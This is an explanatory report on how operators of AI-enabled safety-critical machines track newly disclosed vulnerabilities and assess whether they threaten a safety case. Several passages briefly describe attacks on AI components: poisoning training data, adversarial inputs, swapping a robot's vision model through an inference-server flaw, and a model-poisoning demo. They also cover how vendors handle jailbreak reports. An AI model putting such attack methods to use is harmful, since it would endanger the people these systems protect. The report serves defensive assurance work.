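# Continuous threat-intelligence and vulnerability review for the safety of AI-enabled systems

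## Why can a safe system become unsafe without changing?

Continuous threat-intelligence and vulnerability review means watching for newly discovered weaknesses in a safety-critical system, working out whether any of them could lead to injury, and acting on the findings. This report covers AI-enabled systems, in which a learned model affects a function whose failure can hurt people, as in a driverless vehicle, an automatic drug pump or a chemical plant. Engineers judge such a system safe based on assumptions about what can go wrong. Someone outside the project can find a flaw that makes one of those assumptions false overnight, and the owner then no longer has good grounds for calling the system safe, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

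On 11 May 2026, owners of factory robots from the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots learned of a severe flaw in machines that had not changed. *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), the manufacturer's advisory named after the flaw's public identifier, disclosed that anyone able to reach one network port on the robot's controller could run commands on its operating system without logging in. The flaw scored 9.8 on CVSS, a scale that rates technical severity from 0 to 10. An attack required the robot's Dashboard Server interface to be on and reachable by the attacker, and nobody had reported an attack that used the flaw.

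Such a flaw is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method or program for using a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, here version 5.25.1 of the robot's software. For owners who could not update at once, the company recommended compensating controls, which lower the risk without removing the flaw, such as putting the robot behind a firewall or switching the interface off. Threat intelligence is information about who attacks which systems, how, and through which vulnerabilities. The remark that nobody had reported an attack is a small example.

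Disclosing the flaw increases the danger because attackers no longer have to find it themselves, even though the robot was just as open to attack in April. Disclosure also removes the owner's reason for believing that outsiders could not command the robot.

### What a safety case takes for granted

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a robot moving while a person is in its path. Safety engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how bad each one is, and add barriers until they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They present the result in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and offshore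 oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own. The paper concedes that industries use the method because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

Every such argument rests on claims that engineers assert without justifying, which *Security Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield) calls assumptions. A typical one is "Only our own staff can send commands to this controller", and often nobody has written it down. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, 2025) sets out to classify defeaters, which are gaps in evidence or reasoning that call a safety case into question. A newly disclosed vulnerability can be a defeater that appears after the engineers have signed the case.

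### Accidents and adversaries

Safety engineering developed around accidents, such as a relay sticking, a sensor drifting or an operator misreading a gauge. Engineers can estimate a failure rate from the records of many relays, use it in a calculation and expect it to hold next year. In robotics, according to *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021), designers often fix a tolerable range of uncertainty and build for the worst case within it. This works well enough for relay failures because, unlike attacks, they are not deliberate attempts to reach the edge of that range.

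A safe system can become unsafe without changing because attackers change. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts "Murphy's computer", which has to survive random errors, with "Satan's computer", where an intelligent adversary repeatedly tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) makes the same point in terms of assumptions. Any engineered system works as long as its environment meets certain conditions. In security, someone in the environment is trying to break those conditions, so a system can fail even if its builders followed the best practice of the day.

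Above all, this makes the probability estimates less reliable. Johnson and Kelly (2019) point out in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* that likelihood is harder to estimate for threats than for faults. Often an attack has not happened because nobody wanted to carry it out, rather than because nobody could. Publishing an article about a network controller may therefore make it fail more often, which is not true of a valve.

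Safety and security can also conflict. Safety engineers value openness, but a transparent safety case shows an attacker the system's weak points. Many trains and power plants stop when something goes wrong. This is the right response to a fault, but Netkachova and Bloomfield observe that it also makes them fairly easy to shut down on purpose.

### The 2013 argument

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, argued that safety analysis has to count deliberate attack among the causes of hazards. They noted that engineers now build safety systems with commodity computers and network equipment and standard protocols, and that the "air gap" supposedly separating these systems from the outside world is often a myth. People who can reach a safety system can attack it, so a safety case that considers only benign events leaves out a cause of accidents.

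In one outline safety case for a device such as an infusion pump, the top claim is that the device delivers its service acceptably. This divides into a claim about the present and a claim about the future. The original claim about the future covers events such as component failures and changes in the surroundings. Once the analyst considers attackers, it must also cover malicious events, whose nature changes with the threat, and protections that weaken as attackers become more capable. Equipment may therefore have a shorter useful life than its owner planned. The hazards, such as an overdose, stay the same, but the estimate of how likely they are to lead to an accident may change.

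The paper distinguishes threats that a system is designed to withstand from threats beyond the design basis, which its designers either dismissed as not credible or never thought of. A new vulnerability can turn an attack they dismissed into one they have to plan for. Bloomfield and his co-authors therefore asked for an analysis of the impact on the safety case when new vulnerabilities are discovered.

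This argument is based on a skeleton case and has not been tested in a field trial, but it has still persuaded official bodies. *Security-informed safety*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, tells operators that a safety case is incomplete and unconvincing if it ignores security. A more serious objection is that several major patches can arrive before the analysis is finished. Johnson and Kelly agree that security can undermine a safety argument, but in 2019 they found it unclear how anyone could add new threat intelligence to the analysis of a system already in service without evaluating the whole system again. They proposed keeping the safety and security analyses separate and having the two teams exchange information at agreed points.

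### Barriers that fail together

Safety engineers usually stack several barriers and count on them very rarely all failing at once. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) examines the arithmetic behind this for a chemical reactor that may overflow. Suppose the control system fails once in ten years, the operators fail to step in one time in ten, and the dike around the tank fails one time in a hundred. Multiplying these gives one uncontained overflow in 10,000 years. The target is one in a million years, so the plant needs an automatic safety system that cuts the risk by a factor of about 100. With the other causes of overflow included, the factor is 113, so the safety system may fail at most once in every 113 times it is needed.

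The multiplication is valid only if the failure of one barrier makes the failure of the next no more likely. For that reason plants give the control system and the safety system separate sensors, valves and power supplies. Many still leave a data link between the two, and an attacker who has taken over the control system can use it to reach the safety system. Let *a* be the probability that an attacker compromises the safety system directly, *b* the probability of compromising the control system directly, and *c* the probability of crossing the link from there. The probability that the safety system falls to an attack is then

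*a* + *bc* − *abc*

The paper's design values are 0.003 for *a*, 0.033 for *b* and 0.0426 for *c*, so about a third of the danger to the safety system comes through the link. An attacker can also cross the link in the other direction. With both directions included, the probability of losing both systems is about 0.0023, more than fifteen times the product of their separate probabilities. The required risk reduction rises from 113 to 500.

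These attack probabilities are illustrative. The researchers based them on their own penetration tests and a public vulnerability database, and say no agreed data exist. In their model, no safety system meets the target once *a* exceeds roughly 0.0067, however reliable its hardware. The existence of this limit matters more than the exact numbers. One new vulnerability in the safety controller could push a plant past that limit.

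In 2017, attackers moved through the office and plant networks of a petrochemical facility in the Middle East and installed malware on its last safety barrier, the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes this attack and attributes it to a Russian state research institute. The malware gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, but its bugs happened to cause an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant shut itself down safely.

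Sometimes an attacker can use the same access to defeat both the control and the safety barrier. The security researcher Andreas Makris found flaws in Yarbo's garden robots, which come with mowing blades, and remotely took over a stranger's machine. Even after someone pressed the physical emergency stop, a remote operator could release it, according to Хакер's *Исследователь нашел бэкдор и множество уязвимостей в газонокосилках-роботах* (2026). A barrier can also make an attack possible. *Safety Graph* (2026) describes attacks that work only because a plant responds to a physical fault as its safety rules prescribe. In a standard model of a chemical process, the critical failure appeared unreachable when attacks and faults were analyzed separately, but analyzing them together revealed a path to it.

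### What AI adds

A learned model depends on a lot of other software. A machine that recognises people in camera images may need numerical libraries, an inference server (the program that passes data to the model and returns its answers), a graphics processor with its driver, and a channel for updates. Different suppliers maintain these parts and revise them often, and any of them can contain a vulnerability. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies warn that AI makes industrial systems more complex and can open new routes of attack, especially if it needs an internet connection. Many robots are particularly vulnerable by nature, according to the University of York's *1.4 Impact of security on safety*.

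Nobody can fully specify how the model should behave. An engineer can write down when a pressure valve must open, but not what every possible image of a person looks like, so the safety case has to rely on test results. Habli and colleagues note that established safety standards assume a high degree of control over the system and its surroundings, and that AI reduces this control as it takes over tasks from people. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that conventional safety cases worked well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning and for applications with a security focus. When a model makes a strange mistake, engineers may struggle to tell whether someone tampered with it or it was simply wrong.

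Some weaknesses lie in what the model has learned. An attacker may corrupt the training data or find an input that the model reliably misreads, even if the surrounding code is correct. There may then be no conventional patch. CISA and its partners therefore want suppliers to go beyond ordinary vulnerability disclosure and tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

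### A robot on a factory floor

A hypothetical but ordinary example is a tall wheeled robot that carries parts between workstations in a factory. It steers using a camera and a model that recognises people, vehicles and loads. The model runs on an edge computer, a small onboard computer with a graphics processor. A fleet server elsewhere in the factory sends the robot its tasks and software updates. A separate laser scanner sweeps a flat plane just above the floor and cuts power to the motors when something, such as a person's legs, crosses it. Only the camera can detect people or loads above that plane, such as a worker leaning out from a low platform or a load hanging from a crane.

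The safety case for this robot depends on the model on the edge computer being the one the engineers tested, and on only genuine updates being able to replace it. If the robot checks updates by digital signature, the second assumption holds only while nobody can forge a signature, which a discovery made far outside the factory could make possible. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency said AI companies had told it of discoveries that threaten encryption systems. The warning wasn't about any particular robot, but this robot's owner would have to find out which algorithm signs its updates.

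Now suppose a researcher discloses a flaw in the inference server that lets anyone on the factory network swap the model for another. The robot drives as it did the day before, and the scanner still works. But the camera was the only barrier protecting the worker on the platform, and the argument that it will work is no longer supported.

The owner and the manufacturer now have to decide whether the vulnerability matters for safety and, if it does, what to do and when. Many vulnerabilities do not affect safety. Modern Robotics describes a new database whose compilers judged that 81 of 255 robot flaws could have serious physical effects, based on their own analysis and not on recorded attacks. A flaw that exposes the robot's maintenance schedule, for example, may score high on severity but injure nobody. If the vulnerability does matter, patching immediately puts software into service that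 nobody has checked on this robot, while waiting leaves the model open to replacement.

They must also decide whether the safety case still holds, both while the flaw remains and after the fix. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording challenges to a safety case, with fields for the claim affected, its assumptions, the event that raised the doubt and the response. For this robot, the card would name the claim that the camera detects people above the scanning plane. The card should stay open until someone has re-established that claim or kept the robot away from every place where safety depends on it.

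## Where does news of vulnerabilities come from?

News of a vulnerability usually starts with a researcher, passes through the manufacturer and one or more public databases, and reaches the operator of a robot or a drug pump weeks or months later. News of a 2026 flaw in NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter took this route. The program reads temperature, memory use and errors from a server's graphics processors and publishes them on the network so staff can spot problems. A factory that runs its AI models on a central server might well use it.

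Michael Katchinskiy, a researcher at Lava, began by looking for these exporters where anyone on the internet could read them. In four scans between March and May, he and his team found more than 2,000 such servers, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). About a quarter also had debugging pages that an outsider could overload, which would crash the exporter and possibly slow any model on the same machine. The team first blamed careless operators, but then saw the same behaviour in NVIDIA's official package with its default settings.

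Lava reported the flaw to NVIDIA. Researchers normally report flaws privately so that the manufacturer can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the problem. Until then, operators don't know about it either. The flaw also needed a CVE, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability, and was assigned CVE-2026-47483. Hundreds of organisations can assign CVEs, including NVIDIA. According to a company founder quoted in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), some flaws get a CVE almost immediately and others wait weeks or months, depending on who assigns it.

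A manufacturer's advisory is usually the first document to list the affected versions and the fix. NVIDIA published its advisory on the flaw in the exporter on 28 July 2026 and rated it 8.2 out of 10 for severity. Help Net Security covered the flaw on 9 October, so operators who relied on the trade press heard of it ten weeks late. Anyone can subscribe to NVIDIA's advisories, but only operators who know they have the exporter would think to read this one.

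### The US database and the flood of 2026

Every CVE also goes into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST maintains. NIST's analysts once aimed to "enrich" every entry by adding a severity score and a structured list of affected products. The product list matters most to operators because many scanning tools compare it with the software they find on a machine.

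Since 15 April 2026, NIST no longer enriches every entry in its vulnerability database (NIST, 2026). According to SecurityWeek (2026), its analysts now concentrate on software that US federal agencies use, on a class of critical software defined in a presidential order, and on the KEV catalogue, which is CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Other entries stay in the database as "lowest priority", and these could easily include a flaw in a robot controller. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss flaws with a high impact, and it accepts requests by email to enrich specific entries. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that assigned the CVE has supplied one. Manufacturers often assign CVEs for their own products, so their ratings now often stand without an independent check.

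NIST made the change because of the volume of new CVEs. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November and that the tracker CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In September, a forecasting site had expected 96,000 by the end of the year (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). October brought nearly 17,500 new NVD entries, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to figures in International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026). NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any previous year, but still fell behind. It moved its older backlog, which NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) puts at about 29,000 entries, into a category called "Not Scheduled".

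Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code. However, few records credit an AI. NDTV cites 1,061 in the first half of the year. The totals are also a poor measure of danger, because organisations differ in which bugs they assign CVE numbers to. In 2024, the Linux project began assigning CVEs to thousands of bug fixes copied into older versions, which inflated the counts for 2024 and 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026).

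Repairs to the system are at an early stage. In September 2026 CISA published a framework for improving CVE records, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that the framework has no targets or deadlines. According to todb's *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (2026), NIST asked outside experts to advise it by 13 October on using AI to fix the database.

### Other sources of warning

CISA adds a flaw to its KEV catalogue only if the flaw has a CVE, there is reliable evidence of an attack, and the owner can do something about it. By NDTV's count, CISA confirmed 245 exploited flaws in 2025 and 283 so far in 2026, about three for every 1,000 reported. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its broader catalogue this year, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Because the two lists differ so much, a flaw's absence from KEV is weak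 evidence that nobody is exploiting it. Evidence of an attack can also take months to surface, whereas VulnCheck saw the first attempt against a supermarket refrigeration controller 100 minutes after the controller's flaws appeared in the NVD.

The European Vulnerability Database, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives operators a second public record of vulnerabilities. Since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report certain flaws to the authorities, and these reports will feed the database. But a reported flaw appears there only after a fix or mitigation exists and with the manufacturer's agreement, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). An operator who needs to isolate a machine before then will need another source.

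Sector sharing groups can be faster than public databases. In Health-ISAC, hospitals, drug companies and device manufacturers exchange warnings in confidence, including signs of an attack that are not yet in any public database. A hospital may learn there that another hospital's pumps have behaved oddly, long before anyone has found the flaw responsible. This only works if members report what they see. ENISA's 2026 index gives important European organisations 26.30 out of 100 for sharing information with their peers, and the agency wants more companies to join such groups.

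Two sources cover AI specifically. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, such as corrupting training data, with case studies. An engineer can use it to work out which of these methods would work on a robot's camera model, but it doesn't send alerts about flaws in particular versions of software libraries. The AI Incident Database collects journalists', users' and researchers' reports of harm, which volunteers and editors sort by type. It held 1,130 incidents at the end of 2024. These reports can show that a kind of failure happens in practice, but only after it has harmed someone or nearly done so.

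### Matching a warning to a machine

An operator who receives an advisory has to find out whether they have the affected software. This requires an inventory of machines, their software and the networks they connect to, as well as someone responsible for checking. In *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management*, Kholoosi, Le and Babar (2026) reviewed 57 studies of practitioners and found that uncertainty about who is responsible was among the most persistent problems.

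The owner of a robot can see its model number but not the dozens of software libraries inside it. To identify them, the owner needs a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components and how they relate. With an SBOM for the parts-carrying robot in the factory, its owner could learn within minutes which version of an inference server the edge computer runs. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to produce SBOMs from December 2027, but not to give them to customers, so a buyer who wants one should make it a requirement in the purchase contract.

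An ordinary SBOM lists code, but a learned model is mostly numbers, so the two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. An entry can record where a model came from, which data it was trained on, and its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. By comparing hashes, the owner can check whether the model on the robot is the one the engineers tested. If someone later discovers that an attacker tampered with a dataset, the owner can use the dataset records to find which models were trained on it.

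Most tools then look for a vulnerable version number, which can cause both false alarms and missed flaws. Suppliers of Linux often copy a security fix into an old version without changing its main version number, so a tool flags software that is already safe. A tool may also flag a flaw in a feature that the product never uses. If a manufacturer has copied a vulnerable library into its own program under another name, or if the tool relies on the NVD's product list and NIST has not filled it in, the tool finds nothing and an operator can easily conclude that the product is safe.

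Exposure to a vulnerability also depends on configuration. If two factories run the same version of the DCGM Exporter, one on a closed network and the other on a port that anyone can reach, an outsider can crash only the exposed one.

A manufacturer can clear up some of this with a VEX statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a vulnerability affects a particular product. The possible answers are affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation. A manufacturer that answers "not affected" should give a reason, such as that the product does not contain the vulnerable code or that an attacker cannot reach it. The first reason holds as long as the product stays the same, but the second may depend on a firewall that the owner's staff could later reconfigure. The second reason therefore belongs among the assumptions of the safety case, where someone will check it again.

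### Flaws at each layer of an AI system

In August 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's widely used inference server. Used together, they let an attacker who had not logged in take over the server, steal its models and change the models' answers. Wiz had reported the flaws to NVIDIA on 15 May and NVIDIA released the fix on 4 August, so operators learned of the problem almost twelve weeks after NVIDIA did.

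Another serious flaw in Triton in 2026 let callers bypass its login check. *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server <= 26.02*, an entry in a commercial scanner's catalogue, offers a way to detect the flaw, but its description, risk and recommendation fields all read "not available". An operator could learn from the scanner that a server is vulnerable without learning what to do about it.

Engineers often run the inference server in a container, which isolates a program from others on the same machine. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the graphics processor. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, rated 9.0, that let a malicious container take over the whole machine. On a robot, such a flaw could let a container that only handles log files interfere with the one that recognises people. The graphics processor's driver, which sits beneath the containers, runs with high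 privileges, and NVIDIA issues security fixes for it several times a year.

Model files can be dangerous because some formats can carry program code along with the model's numbers. PyTorch, one of the most common machine-learning libraries, has a restricted loading mode meant to prevent such code from running, but in April 2025 its developers disclosed that a crafted file could bypass it. Attackers can also reach a model through a flaw in neighbouring software. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes how researchers used a flaw in NVIDIA's software for AI agents to reach Ollama, a program that runs models locally, and permanently change a model's behaviour.

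Some flaws are further upstream, in the systems companies use to store data and manage servers. On 24 November 2026 NVIDIA disclosed three in AIStore, which holds training data. Security NEXT's *AI向けストレージ基盤「NVIDIA AIStore」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that the worst let outsiders use management functions without logging in, and possibly alter the data. Altered data would affect a robot only after its next model update, and nothing on the robot itself would match the CVE. Two months earlier NVIDIA had fixed 14 flaws in a tool that automates server management, including a built-in credential that scored 9.8 for severity, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026).

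The parts of a robot exchange messages through middleware, often ROS 2, a free set of robot software. In 2021 CISA warned of flaws in several products that implement DDS, the messaging standard on which ROS 2 usually runs. An owner who searched the databases only for "ROS 2" would have missed these flaws. Sensors also have weaknesses that no version number identifies. For example, researchers have made a laser scanner report objects that were not there by shining a laser at it. This attack works because of how the sensor measures distance.

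A fleet server has the same problems as any other business server. In November 2026 some European governments took sites offline until they could patch flaws in PHP, a language that many websites use. The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* reports that in the same week there were breaches tied to LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to AI models, and news that the Indian certificate authority eMudhra had used a very weak cryptographic key. Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of servers. If a robot downloads its updates from a server that such an authority vouches for, a weak key could let an attacker impersonate that server, and only a separate signature on the update itself would stop a false update. The owner would not find this weakness in the robot's SBOM, because the key belongs to the certificate authority.

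### Weaknesses that never get a CVE

All of this depends on somebody being able to report a flaw and the vendor accepting it as one. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) tested whether this holds for 264 AI vendors, taken from the research firm Gartner's market lists in nine AI categories. They checked each company's website, bug-bounty platforms and search engines for its disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a flaw and which flaws count.

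The researchers found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the 264 companies, or 36%. The other 168 had a policy or at least a contact address, but only 48 mentioned AI weaknesses. They sorted the companies into three groups: 46 that said which AI reports they wanted, 115 that accepted reports but were silent about AI, and 103 that either rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely.

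Where policies took a position on AI weaknesses, they usually accepted those that resemble ordinary security problems. Model theft was in scope in 90% of cases, and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err) in 80%. Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions) was in scope in 27%, and hallucination (a model making something up) in 17%. Most vendors' policies did not mention AI at all, so someone whose robot depends on a camera cannot assume that the vendor's policy covers adversarial examples.

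A company's policy on vulnerability reports doesn't establish how it will act on them. It may fix a flaw that someone emails to its engineers even if it has no policy, or fail to act on reports despite having a generous one. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told several makers of language software that invisible characters could mislead their models, and most made no fix at the time. The sample consists of companies that sell models, AI applications and machine-learning tools. Makers of robots and infusion pumps may behave differently, though many of them buy from companies like these.

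If a vendor does not regard a misread image as a vulnerability, it is unlikely to publish an advisory or assign a CVE, so an operator's scanner will have nothing to match. If a researcher shows that a certain pattern on a jacket makes a person invisible to a factory robot's camera model, the news might appear only in a conference paper. To learn of it, the operator needs someone to read that literature or a purchase contract that obliges the supplier to pass such findings on. Piao and colleagues found that vendors tended to address AI weaknesses in their policies after those weaknesses had appeared in academic papers and real incidents, so an operator who relies on the vendor may wait a long time for a warning.

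### The European duty to report

Until recently, most manufacturers could decide whether to tell anyone about an attack on their products. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected hardware and software sold in the Union to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. An attacker taking over the channel a manufacturer uses to send out updates would be a severe incident, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026). Organisations that support open-source software have a narrower reporting duty.

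The deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, which the European Commission takes to mean when it is reasonably certain after a prompt initial assessment. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the stages. An early warning is due within 24 hours, and a notification with general information and a first assessment is due within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a patch or other corrective measure becoming available. The final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

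Manufacturers file each report once, through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform. The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That CSIRT passes it to the CSIRTs in the other countries where the product is sold, and national CSIRTs share some of the information with market surveillance authorities. In exceptional cases, the CSIRT that first receives a report may delay passing it on for security reasons, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting.

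Operators are not on that distribution list. They should hear from the manufacturer. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* explains that manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. The 24-hour and 72-hour limits apply to the reports to the authorities, and the article gives no fixed number of hours for informing users.

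The platform opened on schedule (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The reporting duty covers products already on the market. On 5 November, after a new wave of attacks on refrigeration systems, EU agencies publicly reminded manufacturers that they must use the platform (WAM, 2026, *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems*). The Act's other main requirements, including those for handling vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited, apply from 11 December 2027.

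The EU Cyber Resilience Act excludes several of the machines most likely to hurt people, including medical devices, type-approved vehicles and certified aviation products, because other laws cover them. Mondaq's *Exclusions and transitional scope under the EU Cyber Resilience Act* distinguishes fitness trackers, which the Act covers, from infusion pumps, which it does not. Vehicle regulations govern the security of a car's control units, according to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*. The Act normally covers factory robots. It generally does not cover cloud services sold on their own, but Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that it can if a product needs the service to function. A robot might need its manufacturer's fleet server, for example.

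The trigger for reporting is also narrow, because the regulation requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited" the flaw. Nobody had reported an attack through the Universal Robots flaw when the company disclosed it, so under this rule the company would not have to report the same flaw today. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that AI makes the trigger unworkable, because if automated tools constantly probe every exposed product, evidence of exploitation will be either everywhere or too faint to find. "Everywhere" is probably an exaggeration, since a probe is not yet a successful attack and he works for Alias Robotics, which develops the kind of automated defence he recommends. His point about faint evidence is stronger. Many robots keep few security logs, so an attack can leave the manufacturer with no evidence to report.

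## How is a vulnerability's effect on safety assessed?

Once an operator has matched an advisory to a machine, an assessor has to work out whether the flaw could injure anyone. The assessor checks whether the vulnerable component is present and in use, whether the vulnerable function is switched on, whether an attacker can reach it, and what they would control if they got in. A safety engineer then determines which safety function that control could affect, which barriers would still work, and who could be hurt and how badly.

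A firm "no" at any point ends the assessment until the fact behind it changes, so the assessor should record that fact.

The early questions need checking by hand, because a scanner's match may be wrong. *From critical to controlled*, a practitioner's guide for factories published by Help Net Security, describes a scan that reported seven vulnerable versions of Adobe software on one computer. The author found no trace of the older versions, and the findings disappeared after a restart and a second scan. On a production line, checking by hand can mean waiting weeks for a planned stop, so the guide advises carrying on with the other questions in the meantime. Whether an attacker can reach the machine often matters most. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 poses less risk behind two well-configured firewalls than on an open network where the machine still has its default password.

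The guide's seven steps cover checking whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a particular plant, then accepting the risk or fixing the flaw. A safety assessment must also determine how the attack would affect the machine. Crashing a computer may be harmless if it runs a conveyor that stops, but not if it runs a ventilator.

### Three ways to rate a flaw

Operators rarely have time to trace every flaw this far, so they use rating systems to decide which to look at first. The three most widely used measure different things.

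| System | Inputs | Output | Where injury enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4 | Ease of attack and effect on computer systems, plus threat and local conditions if the owner supplies them | Score from 0 to 10 | Only if the owner enters it |
| EPSS | Evidence of past attacks, facts about the flaw, mentions online | Probability of exploitation in the next 30 days | Nowhere |
| SSVC | Exploitation so far, exposure, ease of automating the attack, human impact | One of four priorities for action | Through human impact |

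CVSS belongs to FIRST, a non-profit that supports security incident teams. In version 4, described in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the manufacturer or another assessor fills in eleven base metrics. Five describe the attack: how close the attacker has to be, whether they must defeat built-in protections, whether success depends on conditions such as timing, what privileges they need, and whether a user must take some action. The other six rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and in other affected systems.

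Base scores tend to be high because analysts assume the worst case. If a flaw works only in one configuration, they score it as though every owner used that configuration. The Universal Robots flaw therefore has a base score of 9.8 even for an owner who has switched off the Dashboard Server. Owners can correct the score by entering what they know about attacks so far and about their own network. For example, if their network has no route to the internet, they can change the attacker's position from "network" to "adjacent". If they enter nothing, the formula uses the worst case. Public databases typically give only the base score.

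EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), its first version was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet, and nearly 200 practitioners and researchers then helped shape a more powerful model. The current version also uses malware activity, detections on individual computers and mentions on hundreds of websites. CrowdStrike explains that each flaw gets both a probability and a percentile, which are easy to confuse. A flaw in the 95th percentile ranks above most others but may still be unlikely to be exploited.

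EPSS is an effective way to save work. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, an account by the model's developers, compares it with the common rule of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more on CVSS. That rule caught 74.6% of the flaws that attackers exploited in the following 30 days, but required fixing 50.7% of all flaws. Using EPSS, an organisation could catch about as many by fixing 6% of all flaws. Attackers exploited 47% of the flaws selected using EPSS, compared with only about 6% of those selected by the CVSS rule.

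EPSS is less useful for uncommon equipment. It is trained on observed attacks, and few of the observers are likely to be monitoring robot controllers. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that scores rest on averages and may not match what one organisation sees on its network. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, criticises the data as opaque and warns that the data supply could end if a couple of key contributors withdrew. A low EPSS score is therefore weak reassurance for a plant that a determined attacker has specifically targeted.

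### When 9.8 is harmless and 5.5 is not

Two invented flaws show how far severity can be from danger. One is in a server that stores copies of robots' maintenance records. Anyone on the network can take the server over completely without logging in, which gives 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1, the version before 4. But the server can't send anything to a robot. An attacker could steal or destroy the records and the robots would carry on as before. (This stops being true if technicians use those copies to decide when a robot's brakes need replacing.)

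The other flaw is in an infusion pump. Someone already logged in to the pump with an ordinary account can change its stored settings, but can't read confidential data or crash anything. The flaw scores 5.5. One of the settings is the highest dose the pump will accept. If an attacker raises it, the pump no longer rejects the entry when a nurse types 50 instead of 5, and the patient may die.

CVSS version 4 offers two ways to record that exploiting a flaw could injure someone. The manufacturer may add an optional supplemental note, which does not affect the score. FIRST warns that the absence of this note does not mean a flaw has no effect on safety. The hospital can enter "Safety" in its environmental metrics as the effect on the integrity or availability of other systems, a category that here includes people. This is the most severe value and does affect the score. FIRST reserves it for cases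 where someone could predictably suffer a major injury or worse, so a broken leg and an explosion that kills ten people get the same value.

SSVC makes finer distinctions. CERT/CC developed it to produce a decision instead of a number. For an organisation that runs the affected system, the answers to the four questions in the table determine one of four priorities: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. The fourth question, human impact, combines the effect on safety with the effect on the organisation's ability to do its work.

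CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* defines four levels, with names from the functional-safety standard IEC 61508. For physical harm, "negligible" means minor injuries at worst, "marginal" means major injuries, "critical" means a death and "catastrophic" means several deaths. A flaw that disables a function supporting safe operation is rated at least marginal, even if it hasn't hurt anyone. This suits machines with several barriers, because the loss of one barrier counts even while another still prevents an accident.

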